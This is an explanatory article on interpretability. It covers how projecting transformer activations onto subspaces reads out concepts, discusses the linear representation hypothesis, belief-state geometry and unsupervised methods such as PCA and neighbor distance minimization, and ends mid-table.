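# Reading information from activation subspaces by projection, and whether a subspace is where a concept is stored

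## What are activation subspaces and projections?

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, usually applies a nonlinear function, and outputs a new list. The list a layer outputs for one input to the network is called the layer's activation. An activation with d entries is a vector in d-dimensional space. An activation subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional analogue of a plane through the origin of that space. Projecting an activation onto the subspace keeps the part of the activation that lies in it and drops the rest. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, use such projections to read information about the input from a network's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, or which player holds a given square of a game board.

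### Layers and the residual stream

Much of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each of them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a vector that the network looks up in a table. Each layer then computes something from the current vector and adds its result to it, so that after layer ℓ

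h = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer ℓ.

Attention layers, which carry information from one token's vector to another's, alternate with MLP layers, which work on each token separately. If we set aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, both kinds "read" from the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix. They "write" to it by multiplying their result by another matrix and adding the product back.

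The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. An attention head, one of the units that work in parallel inside an attention layer, often handles only 64 or 128 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads can therefore write to entirely separate subspaces and never interact.

### Directions, bases and subspaces

A direction is a vector of length 1. The dot product u·h measures how far an activation h extends along the direction u. It is computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding one or more chosen directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two different directions give a plane unless they are opposite.

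A basis is a minimal set of directions that can be scaled and added together to make every vector in the subspace. There is only one way to make each vector from a given basis, and the amounts of each direction it uses are its coordinates. A plane has infinitely many bases, and switching between them changes the coordinates of vectors without moving the vectors themselves.

The d numbers that a computer stores for an activation are its coordinates in the basis whose directions are the separate entries. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition* that whether this basis is special depends on the architecture. Where a layer applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, the entries form what they call a privileged basis, and the entries are called neurons. Word embeddings and the residual stream have no privileged basis. For example, one could multiply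 a word embedding by any invertible matrix M and the weights that follow by M⁻¹, and the network would produce identical outputs from different entries. So there is no reason to expect a single entry of the residual stream, such as entry 1,507, to represent grammatical number, and an analyst has to search for directions that mix many entries.

### Orthogonal projection

Take k directions in d-dimensional space, all perpendicular to one another, and make them the columns of a matrix U with d rows and k columns. The orthogonal projection onto the subspace they build is

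P = UUᵀ,

where Uᵀ is U with its rows and columns exchanged. The formula does two things in turn. Multiplying h by Uᵀ takes the dot product of h with each of the k directions, which gives k coordinates. Multiplying those coordinates by U then adds up the directions in the amounts found. The outcome, Ph, is again a vector with d entries, and it is the point of the subspace nearest to h.

People often call both Uᵀh and UUᵀh "the projection". The coordinates Uᵀh are a short list of numbers that one can plot or feed to a classifier. The projected vector UUᵀh has as many entries as the original activation, so one can put it back into the network. Only the coordinates depend on the choice of basis for the subspace. If R is a rotation within the subspace, replacing U by UR changes the coordinates to RᵀUᵀh but leaves the projected vector unchanged, because URRᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ.

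Because the columns of U are perpendicular and have length 1, UᵀU is the identity matrix, and projecting twice does the same as projecting once: UUᵀUUᵀ = UUᵀ. What the projection drops, h − Ph, is perpendicular to everything in the subspace. (The transformer literature also uses "projection" loosely for multiplication by any matrix, as in the "down-projection" of an MLP layer. Such a matrix need not satisfy any of this.)

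For example, let the subspace be the line along u = (1,1,0)/√2 and let the activation be h = (3,1,2). The coordinate is u·h = (3 + 1)/√2 = 4/√2, or about 2.83. Multiplying u by this coordinate gives the projected vector, (2,2,0). The dropped part is (1,−1,2), which is orthogonal to the line because its dot product with (1,1,0) is zero.

The activation (0,4,−5) is quite different, but its coordinate is also (0 + 4)/√2 = 4/√2, so it projects to the same point, (2,2,0). So does every other vector whose first two entries add up to 4, whatever its third entry is. These vectors form a plane, and the projection maps the whole plane to one point. We can't tell from that point alone which of them the network produced.

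That loss is deliberate. If the sum of the first two entries tracks the property of interest, the projection keeps that sum and removes everything else. If the third entry matters too, we can add the direction (0,0,1) to U. The two activations then project to different points, (2,2,2) and (2,2,−5). The loss is much larger in real networks, where projecting a 4,096-dimensional activation onto a plane discards variation in 4,094 dimensions.

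"Nearest" and "perpendicular" depend on how we measure lengths and angles. The examples above use the ordinary Euclidean measure, but Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) observe in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that training does not single it out. Some analysts therefore first rescale the space by whitening, or use an oblique projection instead.

### Probes, superposition and patching

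A probe is a small model that an analyst trains to predict a property of the input from a network's activations, while the network stays fixed. A linear probe with a single output computes a weighted sum w·h + b, where h is the activation vector, and may then apply a threshold. The term w·h is the coordinate of h along the direction of w, multiplied by the length of w. Apart from this scaling and the constant b, the probe is therefore a projection onto a line whose direction is learned from labelled examples.

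Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions, where "feature" is the usual term for a property of the input that activations represent. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so the extra features must use directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This causes what Elhage and colleagues call interference, in which one active feature looks like slight activity in others. Interference stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

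Subspace patching is an intervention in which the analyst runs the network on an input B, replaces the part of its activation that lies in a chosen subspace with the corresponding part from another input A, and continues the run from h_B + P(h_A − h_B). If h_A is (3,1,2), h_B is (1,−1,5) and the subspace is the line used above, the patched activation is (3,1,5). Its coordinate along the line now matches that of h_A, and everything perpendicular to the line still comes from h_B.

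In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain patching with an example about landmarks. Input A is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and input B is "The Colosseum is in". The analyst runs the model on B but replaces one component's whole activation with its activation from A. If the model then outputs "Paris", the component seems to matter for recalling where a landmark is. They then show that this inference can fail when the analyst replaces only the part of the activation that lies in a subspace.

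### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis motivates the use of projections. In the wording that Elhage and colleagues popularized, networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space, and the activation is a sum of those directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. The features may be very complicated functions of the text, because the hypothesis only requires the step from features to activation to be linear.

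The phrase has since spread quickly. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found five papers that used it up to the end of 2022 and 447 new ones in 2025 alone. They also found that its meaning varies. A single counterexample would refute the strong version, that all the features a network uses are directions, but no counterexample could refute the weak version, that at least some are. Lee and colleagues propose testing one concept at a time in a specified model, layer and dataset.

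Even with all of that settled, three separate claims travel under the name.

**A linear probe can read the concept.** There are weights w and a constant b such that, for an activation h, w·h + b gives the concept's value within some tolerated error on the inputs in question. Park and colleagues call this the measurement sense of the linear representation hypothesis. It concerns only how activations vary with inputs, not what the network does afterwards.

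Even if an activation is a sum of feature directions, weighted sums of its coordinates may not recover the features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation (the activation is such a sum) from linear accessibility (weighted sums can recover the features). Suppose that at most s of m features are active at a time. A nonlinear decoder can recover all the features exactly from a number of dimensions proportional to s·log(m/s). Garg and colleagues prove that a linear decoder needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly with the square of s, even if it only has to recover the features approximately.

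They also stress that the direction representing a feature can differ from the weights that read it. If "cat" adds (1,0) to a two-dimensional activation and "happy" adds (1,1), a dot product with the cat direction, (1,0), picks up both features. The weights (1,−1) read "cat" alone because they are perpendicular to the happy direction. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and argue that a direction and a probe are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as d numbers. If the first entry of every activation is doubled, the direction (1,1,0) becomes (2,1,0), but a probe with weights (1,1,0) needs weights (½,1,0) to give the same readings.

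**The network uses the concept linearly.** This claim means that later computation depends on the activation's position along some direction, so moving the activation along that direction changes the concept in the output. Park and colleagues call this the intervention sense, and they also require that the move not change any other concept that can vary independently of this one.

At the very end of a language model this is partly a matter of construction. The model scores each possible next word y by the dot product of the final context vector λ with a vector γ(y) for that word, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. The total cancels when one compares two words, which leaves

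log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ·(γ("queen") − γ("king")).

The network therefore reads its final vector along the difference between the two word vectors. If the difference between "woman" and "man" points the same way, as do the differences for other such pairs, then a single direction serves for gender, and the direction from which gender can be read is also the one the network uses. Lee and colleagues stress that this derivation applies only to the last layer. In earlier layers, where most probing takes place, there is nonlinear computation between the activation and the output. They treat the claim that a concept is linearly decodable as logically distinct from the claim that the network uses it.

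**The concept has a subspace of its own.** On this view, the activation space splits into a subspace that contains all the information about the concept and a perpendicular subspace that contains none. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) describes this split and illustrates it with a two-dimensional picture, in which the vertical axis carries a verb's grammatical number and the horizontal axis carries its lemma, or dictionary form. Setting every vertical coordinate to zero erases the number and leaves the lemma intact.

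This is a much stronger condition than what Park and colleagues call the subspace sense, which requires only that changing the concept alone always shifts the vector along the same line. Other concepts might share that line, and traces of the concept might also appear elsewhere. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than its space has dimensions, so a few concepts may each have their own perpendicular subspace, but not all of them can.

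### Reading a concept and storing it

The language of storage came from descriptions of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe layers as storing information in different subspaces, where it persists until a later layer deletes it, and they compare the dimensions to memory. In this account, one part of the network stores information and another part retrieves it. A readout shows only that an analyst outside the network, who knows the right direction, can predict the concept from the activation.

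An invented network with three-dimensional activations shows that a concept can be read from a subspace that later layers do not use. Let c be 1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and −1 when it is singular, let n be an unrelated number, and let every activation have the form (c, c, n). Suppose that the later layers use only the second entry. Projecting onto the first axis recovers c exactly, but setting the first entry to zero does not change the output, and a new probe can still find c in the second entry.

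The network reads the concept from the second axis, but the concept is not stored only there, because the first axis holds a copy. Projecting out the diagonal (1,1,0)/√2 removes c completely and leaves (0,0,n). Patching along the diagonal also changes the output in the intended way, so an analyst who tried only the diagonal would conclude that the network reads the concept from there, although the later layers ignore its first component. The concept can be read perfectly from either axis or from the diagonal, so these three lines cannot be distinguished by readout alone.

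## Why can a projection reveal a property of one input?

An activation depends on everything the network has computed about its input. In a language model, the vector for one word varies with its spelling, its grammatical role, the topic of the text and the words likely to follow. To tell whether a noun is plural, an analyst has to find a small difference within all this variation. Projection helps by discarding most of the variation unrelated to the chosen property.

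### Signal and noise

Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions, each with independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each input belongs to one of two classes, whose average activations lie 5 units apart along a direction u.

An analyst who does not know u might measure the distance between whole activations. In each dimension, the noise makes two inputs differ by an amount with variance 1 + 1 = 2. The expected squared distance is therefore 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 for two inputs of the same class and 2,000 + 5² = 2,025 for two inputs of different classes. But squared distances vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 89, which is much larger than the difference of 25. If we draw one pair from the same class and one mixed pair, the mixed pair will be farther apart only about 58% of the time.

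Projecting onto u leaves one number per input. This removes the noise from the other 999 dimensions but keeps the class averages 5 apart. Within each class the number still has a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold halfway between the averages puts only about 6 inputs in 1,000 on the wrong side.

The subspace can have more than one dimension, as long as it contains u and is small compared with the whole space. In a 10-dimensional subspace that contains u, the expected squared distance is 20 for pairs of the same class and 45 for pairs of different classes, and the standard deviation for same-class pairs is about 9. A random line is nearly perpendicular to u, so the class averages typically lie only about 5/√1,000 ≈ 0.16 apart along it, which is too small to see against noise of size 1.

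A projection can classify a single input, but finding the right direction takes many inputs. Suppose the analyst estimates u by subtracting one class's average activation from the other's. With 10 labelled examples per class, the noise in the two averages is larger than the difference between the classes, and new inputs from the two classes lie only about 1.7 standard deviations apart along the estimated direction. With 1,000 examples per class, they lie 4.8 standard deviations apart. Good separation on the training examples can be misleading, because some direction will almost always separate 20 points in 1,000 dimensions perfectly, even if the labels are arbitrary. Analysts therefore test a readout on inputs they did not use to fit it.

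Noise in real activations is neither independent nor equal in all directions. If the topic of a text also moves activations along u, projecting onto u keeps that part of the topic's effect. A good readout may then need weights that point away from u, as in the earlier example of "cat" and "happy".

*The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (Hernandez and Andreas, 2021) suggests that grammatical properties need very few dimensions in ELMo and BERT, which represent each word by 1,024 and 768 numbers respectively. Hernandez and Andreas trained a linear map to d dimensions together with a small nonlinear classifier, and found the smallest d that kept accuracy within 5 percentage points of the best they achieved. Part of speech, with 45 possible tags, needed 4 to 10 dimensions. The type of grammatical relation between two words needed 3 to 6, and identifying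 which word another word depends on needed 11 to 21.

When Hernandez and Andreas replaced the part-of-speech tags with arbitrary labels, the classifier needed 26 to 256 dimensions. This suggests that the small subspaces reflect something about grammar rather than a general property of the word vectors. The arbitrary version of the dependency task was an exception. It needed only 7 to 23 dimensions, and they suspect it was too easy. The small subspaces also did not line up with individual entries of the word vectors. A classifier that could only select entries, instead of mixing them, needed more than half of them to do as well.

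### The argument from architecture

The statistical argument depends on the classes differing along a fixed direction. A network could in principle encode a property in a complicated form that no projection would reveal. One reason to expect a simpler encoding is that the network's own components begin by taking weighted sums of their inputs.

A neuron in an MLP layer computes ReLU(w·h + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Two activations with the same w·h produce the same output from that neuron, however much they differ in other directions. Garg and colleagues describe a next layer of d₂ neurons as d₂ linear probes. Attention heads and the output layer also multiply the residual stream by matrices. If a property is available as a weighted sum, any of these components can use it directly.

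But a layer can combine several neurons to recover a property that no single weighted sum reveals. Suppose x and y are two entries of an activation, each either 1 or −1. Thresholding a single weighted sum of x and y can't determine whether they match, but adding the outputs of two neurons can: ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(−x − y) equals 2 when they match and 0 when they don't. So earlier layers don't have to make information linearly available just because an MLP layer begins with a linear step.

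Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, make the stronger claim that the transformer's design makes linear structure necessary. They assume that layers add their outputs to the residual stream, that attention moves information through linear maps, that the network uses the same parameters at every token position, and that a matrix turns the final vector into scores for the possible next words. Standard transformers satisfy these assumptions, apart from layer normalisation. The paper shows that normalisation is mostly harmless here because it turns one fixed feature direction into another, although it also rescales each activation by a different amount.

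Most of the work is done by their definition of a "communicable" feature. Let h(c) be the activation for a context c, f(c) the value of the feature there, and W the output matrix. The feature is communicable if it has the same value in at least two different contexts and if there are fixed weights φ such that

φᵀWh(c) = g(f(c))

for every context, where g is some function that turns the feature's values into numbers. (If g could give every value the same number, φ = 0 would satisfy the equation for any feature at all, so g has to keep different values apart.)

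To prove the theorem, let w = Wᵀφ, so that w·h(c) = g(f(c)). If two contexts have the same feature value, their vectors h(c) have the same coordinate along w and can differ only in directions perpendicular to it. Saurez and colleagues conclude that the information about the feature lies in a subspace that does not depend on the context.

This is correct if "the information about the feature" means what this particular reader obtains. But the definition already assumed that a fixed weighted sum recovers the feature in every context, which is most of what the theorem was supposed to explain. The proof also doesn't rule out other copies of the information elsewhere, such as the one in the earlier invented network with activations (c, c, n).

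In a more informative experiment, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a small MLP. In some runs the model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In other runs the number embeddings formed a circular pattern, and the linear probe succeeded too. A nonlinear output layer evidently allows linear structure but doesn't require it. The MLP layers in the middle of an ordinary transformer also process activations nonlinearly, so the argument is weaker there than just before the output layer, where a linear layer must compute the output from the activations.

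Lee and colleagues note that linear probing and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and become less effective towards the end. They also cite Merullo and colleagues (2025), who studied GPT-J and OLMo 7B and found linear representations of relations whose words often occur together, such as country and capital, but not of those whose words occur together less often, such as company and CEO. Each model's architecture was the same for both kinds of relation, so the difference must have come from the training data.

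Saurez and colleagues' classification tests also show that we can't tell from a model's architecture alone which properties a projection will reveal. They took the activation for a word such as "France", subtracted the average over the competing class words, and projected descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" onto the result. In LLaMA3-8B, the best attention head classified 84% of animals and 83% of countries correctly. In GPT-2 Small, which has the same kinds of linear reader, the best head classified only 25% and 38% correctly, against chance levels of about 17% and 20%. GPT-2 Small may not have computed the classes at all, or may have represented them in a form that this projection missed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise treats linear representation as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

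### Belief states in a small transformer

To test a readout properly, it helps to know exactly what information a network needs for its task. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) knew this because they generated their own training data with a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step.

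Their main process, called Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter that matches the state it is now in (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.85, and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

Three matrices, one per letter, hold these probabilities. Row i and column j of T⁽ᴬ⁾ give the probability that the process moves from state i to state j and emits A. The first entry, for example, is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. Now imagine an ideal observer who knows the matrices but sees only the letters. The observer's knowledge at any point is a list η of three probabilities, one for each hidden state. After seeing a letter x, the observer updates them to

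η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Shai and colleagues call η the belief state. Applying the rule to short sequences gives these values:

| Letters seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
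| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

The last two sequences contain the same letters but lead to different beliefs, because the more recent letter is better evidence about the current state.

The three probabilities add up to 1, so every belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about a different state. Seeing an A maps the triangle onto a smaller one that extends towards the first corner, and B and C do the same for the other two corners. The next letter maps these smaller triangles inwards again. Repeating this produces a fractal, a pattern whose parts resemble the whole.

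Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next letter. It never received the hidden states or the observer's probabilities. They then ran it on every possible sequence that fits in its ten-letter context, recorded the activation a at each position in the final layer, and used linear regression to find the matrix W and the constants c that best predict the belief state b:

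b ≈ Wa + c.

W has three rows and 64 columns. Since the three predictions must add up to 1, they vary in only two dimensions, so the readout depends only on the activation's orthogonal projection onto one plane in the 64-dimensional space. W then changes the coordinates on that plane, which can stretch and skew it. When Shai and colleagues plotted the predictions, which had a mean squared error of about 0.0004, they saw the fractal.

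The researchers checked in several ways whether the regression had imposed the fractal on the activations. The pattern emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the architecture and random starting weights alone. This check matters because random networks can also allow accurate readouts. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs predicted the other 80% about as well. Finally, the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, which kept the fractal as a target but broke its connection to the activations. The regression then mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle.

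These checks show that the activations carry the information linearly, but not that the information is about hidden states rather than the next letter. In Mess3, the probability that the next letter matches state k is 0.114 + 0.659ηₖ. A linear formula therefore converts beliefs into next-letter probabilities and back, so no linear probe can distinguish between them. Still, the output layer alone does not explain the result, because its scores are the logarithms of the next-letter probabilities, up to a shared constant, and these logarithms are not weighted sums of the beliefs.

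Another process, Random–Random–XOR, separates the two possibilities. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the first still helps determine the third. An ideal observer of this process can have 36 different belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit.

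Shai and colleagues used regression to recover belief states from a transformer's activations, then compared the distances between the recovered states with the distances between the true ones. The true distances explained 95% of the variation in the recovered distances (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-bit predictions explained only 31%. So the activations distinguished situations that call for the same next-bit prediction.

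However, no single layer contained this geometry. It appeared only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations from all layers into one long vector. Some of the information may be unnecessary by the final layer, which only has to predict the next bit, and a transformer can also look back at earlier tokens through attention. An analyst can project the joined vector onto a "belief subspace", but no layer of the network receives that vector as its input.

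A transformer can also solve Random–Random–XOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues cite one whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. This counts against explaining the result by architecture alone, and makes it more interesting that training found a linear solution. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the trained network uses the beliefs to make its predictions.

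### Later tests of belief states

Later work found the same geometry in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how a transformer produces this geometry. They interpret attention as moving information within the triangle of beliefs to build up the final pattern.

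A projection is most useful when many properties vary at once, but Mess3 has only one hidden variable. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses five independent hidden processes, run in parallel, and combines their outputs into a single token. Nothing in the 433-token vocabulary shows that there are five parts. Each process has three latent dimensions, so tracking every combination would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10.

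During training, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations fell to about 10, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The belief states of the five processes lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so projecting onto one of them removes the variation caused by the other four, much as in the signal-and-noise example. A larger model with a 480-dimensional residual stream gave similar results, so a shortage of dimensions can't be the whole reason the models represented the processes separately. When the processes were not fully independent, the models still learned separate representations first and added further dimensions later. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to two interacting agents and reports a separate linear representation of each one's beliefs.

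All these networks were trained on the artificial processes themselves. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six existing language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They filled each prompt with 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models and gave no instructions. For each sequence, they fitted a linear regression on 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions and tested it on the other 4,000. Activations in Qwen3.5-9B have 4,096 dimensions, so a regression can fit almost any labels perfectly on 1,000 examples, and only the results on the test positions are informative.

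On those positions, the best layer reached an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. R² was very low for shuffled and random beliefs. In two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-letter probabilities did, so the models had information beyond the immediate prediction. When Balcells and colleagues changed the belief part of the activations, the models' predictions moved towards those the new beliefs implied.

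The high R² values partly reflect a general record of recent letters, though. Balcells and colleagues also gave the models sequences of independent letters, which have no hidden state to track, and calculated what an observer of the full process would have believed after the last few letters. For three of the four example processes, linear regression could recover these beliefs surprisingly well. The extra accuracy on genuine sequences is better evidence, and its size correlated across processes with what the theory predicted. Balcells and colleagues also selected processes that language models predict well, so the result may not hold for others.

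The ideal observer's probabilities can't be calculated for ordinary text because nobody knows its hidden variables. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore added a hidden variable to text. While the language model Gemma-2-2B wrote, he pushed its activations at each token along one of eight fixed directions. From one token to the next, the choice of direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. He then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on about 102 million tokens of this text.

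A linear readout from the new model's best layer predicted the ideal observer's probabilities with an R² of 0.49. It identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. A control model, trained on text where the variable could jump to any of the other seven directions, still reached an R² of 0.41 on the same text. So most of the readout's accuracy came from recognising the current direction from the words themselves. Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 to knowledge of the ring. The two models did equally well on the opening stretch of each document, before the variable first changed, which supports this explanation because knowledge of the ring could not help there.

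## Can meaningful subspaces be found without labels?

Fitting most of the readouts described so far required labels for the inputs, such as parts of speech or an ideal observer's beliefs. This approach can't reveal a property that nobody thought to label. An unsupervised method chooses subspaces from the activations alone, and the analyst then works out what each one represents.

### Directions of greatest variance

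The standard unsupervised method is principal component analysis (PCA). It subtracts the average activation from every activation and finds the direction u along which the coordinate u·h has the largest variance. Each later direction has the largest variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones. These directions are the principal components, and the first k of them span the k-dimensional subspace that preserves the most variance.

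The variance a concept causes depends on how far it moves the activations, not on how much the network relies on it. Suppose one yes-or-no property moves activations 3 units to either side of the average, and another moves them 1 unit to either side along a perpendicular direction. If yes and no are equally common, the variances are 9 and 1. PCA ranks the first property far above the second, even if later layers use both.

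PCA also mixes concepts whose directions are not perpendicular. In the earlier example, "cat" adds (1,0) to an activation and "happy" adds (1,1). If the two vary independently and by equal amounts, the first principal component points along (1, 0.62), between the two concept directions. The second component is perpendicular to the first and also matches neither concept.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network in which the variance a property explained was a poor guide to whether the network used it. The network learned to classify its inputs by two properties, an easy one that needed only a weighted sum of the input and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. It generalised perfectly on both, and its last layer read both answers linearly from the same activations. Yet the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in those activations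 and the hard one only about 5%. The top principal components separated the inputs by the easy property and showed no clear sign of the hard one.

This is partly because networks tend to learn easy properties first, and those learned first take up more of the variance. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap. A related experiment in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) removed the top components instead of keeping them. More components had to be removed to disrupt predictions of the hard property than of the easy one.

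*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in GPT-2, whose activations have 768 dimensions. After block 3, two dimensions held 90% of the variance. Salfati projected the activations in blocks 3 to 8 onto the top principal components and measured perplexity, which reflects how uncertain the model is about the next token. Keeping 8 components, with about 95% of the variance, raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. With 256 components and 99.9% of the variance, it was still 145. The paper is a company preprint with a small evaluation set. Perplexity also depends on everything the model needs for prediction, so these results don't show whether PCA would find any particular concept.

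In the benchmarks that *Understanding AI from the Inside* reviews, PCA did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts and steering models, but it sometimes did better than sparse autoencoders at finding where a model represents something. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions and reconstructs each activation from only a few of them. The review also points out that PCA's fixed set of high-variance directions can miss information that a model encodes only in some contexts.

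### Neighbor distance minimization

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) proposes neighbor distance minimization (NDM), which instead looks for subspaces whose contents vary independently of one another.

Some features are mutually exclusive, like the possible values of a single variable. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "cat". A network that uses superposition can give such features overlapping directions with little interference, because they are never active together. Features that often occur together, such as a particular previous token and a particular topic, would interfere if their directions overlapped. Huang and Hahn therefore expect each group of mutually exclusive features to share a subspace, and the subspaces of different groups to be perpendicular.

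To find these subspaces, NDM learns an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates the activation space and may also reflect it. It then splits the transformed activation Rh into blocks of consecutive coordinates. If R_s contains the rows of R for block s, the block's coordinates are R_s h, and R_sᵀR_s is the orthogonal projection onto its subspace. Together the subspaces span the whole activation space.

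For each activation and each block, NDM finds the other activation whose coordinates in that block are closest. It then adjusts R to minimize

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ distance(R_s hₙ, R_s hₙ*),

where N is the number of activations and hₙ* is the nearest neighbour of hₙ in block s. An activation can have a different neighbour in every block. Since R preserves lengths, it can't reduce the distances by shrinking everything.

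A simple example shows why this should separate variables. Two independent variables, each with 10 equally likely values, are encoded along the two axes of a plane. When the activations are projected onto the correct axes, they take only 10 positions on each. In a sample of 50, an activation then has a 99% chance of sharing its position on a given axis with another. If the axes are turned by 30°, each of the 100 combinations of values has its own position on each axis, and this chance falls to 39%. The wrong rotation therefore leaves activations farther from their neighbours on each axis.

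Huang and Hahn also argue from information theory. Entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a variable is, can be estimated from distances to nearest neighbours. Rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole activation, so if the entropies of the separate blocks fall, the blocks must share less information. The link between NDM and entropy is only approximate, because NDM averages the distances themselves, while the standard estimate averages their logarithms.

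The analyst doesn't know in advance how many blocks there should be or how large, so NDM begins with many small blocks of equal size. During training it estimates the mutual information between each pair, which is how much knowing one block reduces uncertainty about the other. It divides this by the pair's total number of dimensions and merges pairs for which the result exceeds a threshold. Training continues with the merged blocks until no pair is above the threshold. In GPT-2 Small the starting blocks had 32 dimensions, so a variable that needs only two or three would have to share its block with something else.

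### Forty features in twelve dimensions

Huang and Hahn first tried NDM on a toy network of the kind used in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The network compresses 40 features x into a 12-dimensional activation h = Wx and reconstructs them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The features form two groups of 20. For each input, each group has a 75% chance of having one active feature, chosen at random, and otherwise has none.

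After training, the network left 5.9% of the variation in the features unexplained. Directions overlapped within each group but were perpendicular across groups, and each group occupied five dimensions. Using only the activations, NDM started with six two-dimensional blocks and merged them into two six-dimensional blocks, each depending almost entirely on one group.

This structure depended on the statistics of the data and on the network having enough dimensions. When each group was inactive 75% of the time, features from different groups were active together less often, and their directions were no longer fully perpendicular. In another version, with four groups and only 10 dimensions, two groups shared a subspace. NDM also made some mistakes in larger toy networks with 160 or 400 features, although its blocks remained close to the true groups.

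### Five tests in GPT-2 Small

Nobody knows the true groups in a language model, so Huang and Hahn used two tasks for which earlier researchers had traced how GPT-2 Small moves information between layers. In one, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. In the other, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

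Each test changes one piece of information in a sentence. For example, swapping "Mary" and "John" in the opening clause changes the subject's position but not its name. Huang and Hahn patched one subspace at a time with its value from the changed sentence and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer fell, averaged over 1,000 sentences. If the information occupies one subspace, patching it should have a large effect and patching any other should have almost none.

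They summarized this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For effects Δ₁, …, Δ_S in S subspaces,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ).

G is 0 if all the effects are equal and 1 − 1/S if a single subspace has the whole effect. In the test with years, GPT-2's activations had 13 subspaces. Patching one of them lowered the probability of a correct year by 29.7 percentage points, and the next largest effect was 5.4 points. G was 0.72, and Huang and Hahn regard values above 0.6 as satisfactory.

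A partition with one huge subspace could score well just because that subspace contains nearly everything. Huang and Hahn therefore also calculated G after dividing each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions, and again after dividing it by the subspace's variance. The table shows G for the undivided effects, except in its last row, which averages all three versions over the five tests. The strongest baseline clustered the directions of a sparse autoencoder and built perpendicular subspaces from the clusters. The PCA column shows results for the better of two ways of dividing principal components into blocks.

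| Information changed | Layer | NDM | Autoencoder clusters | PCA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
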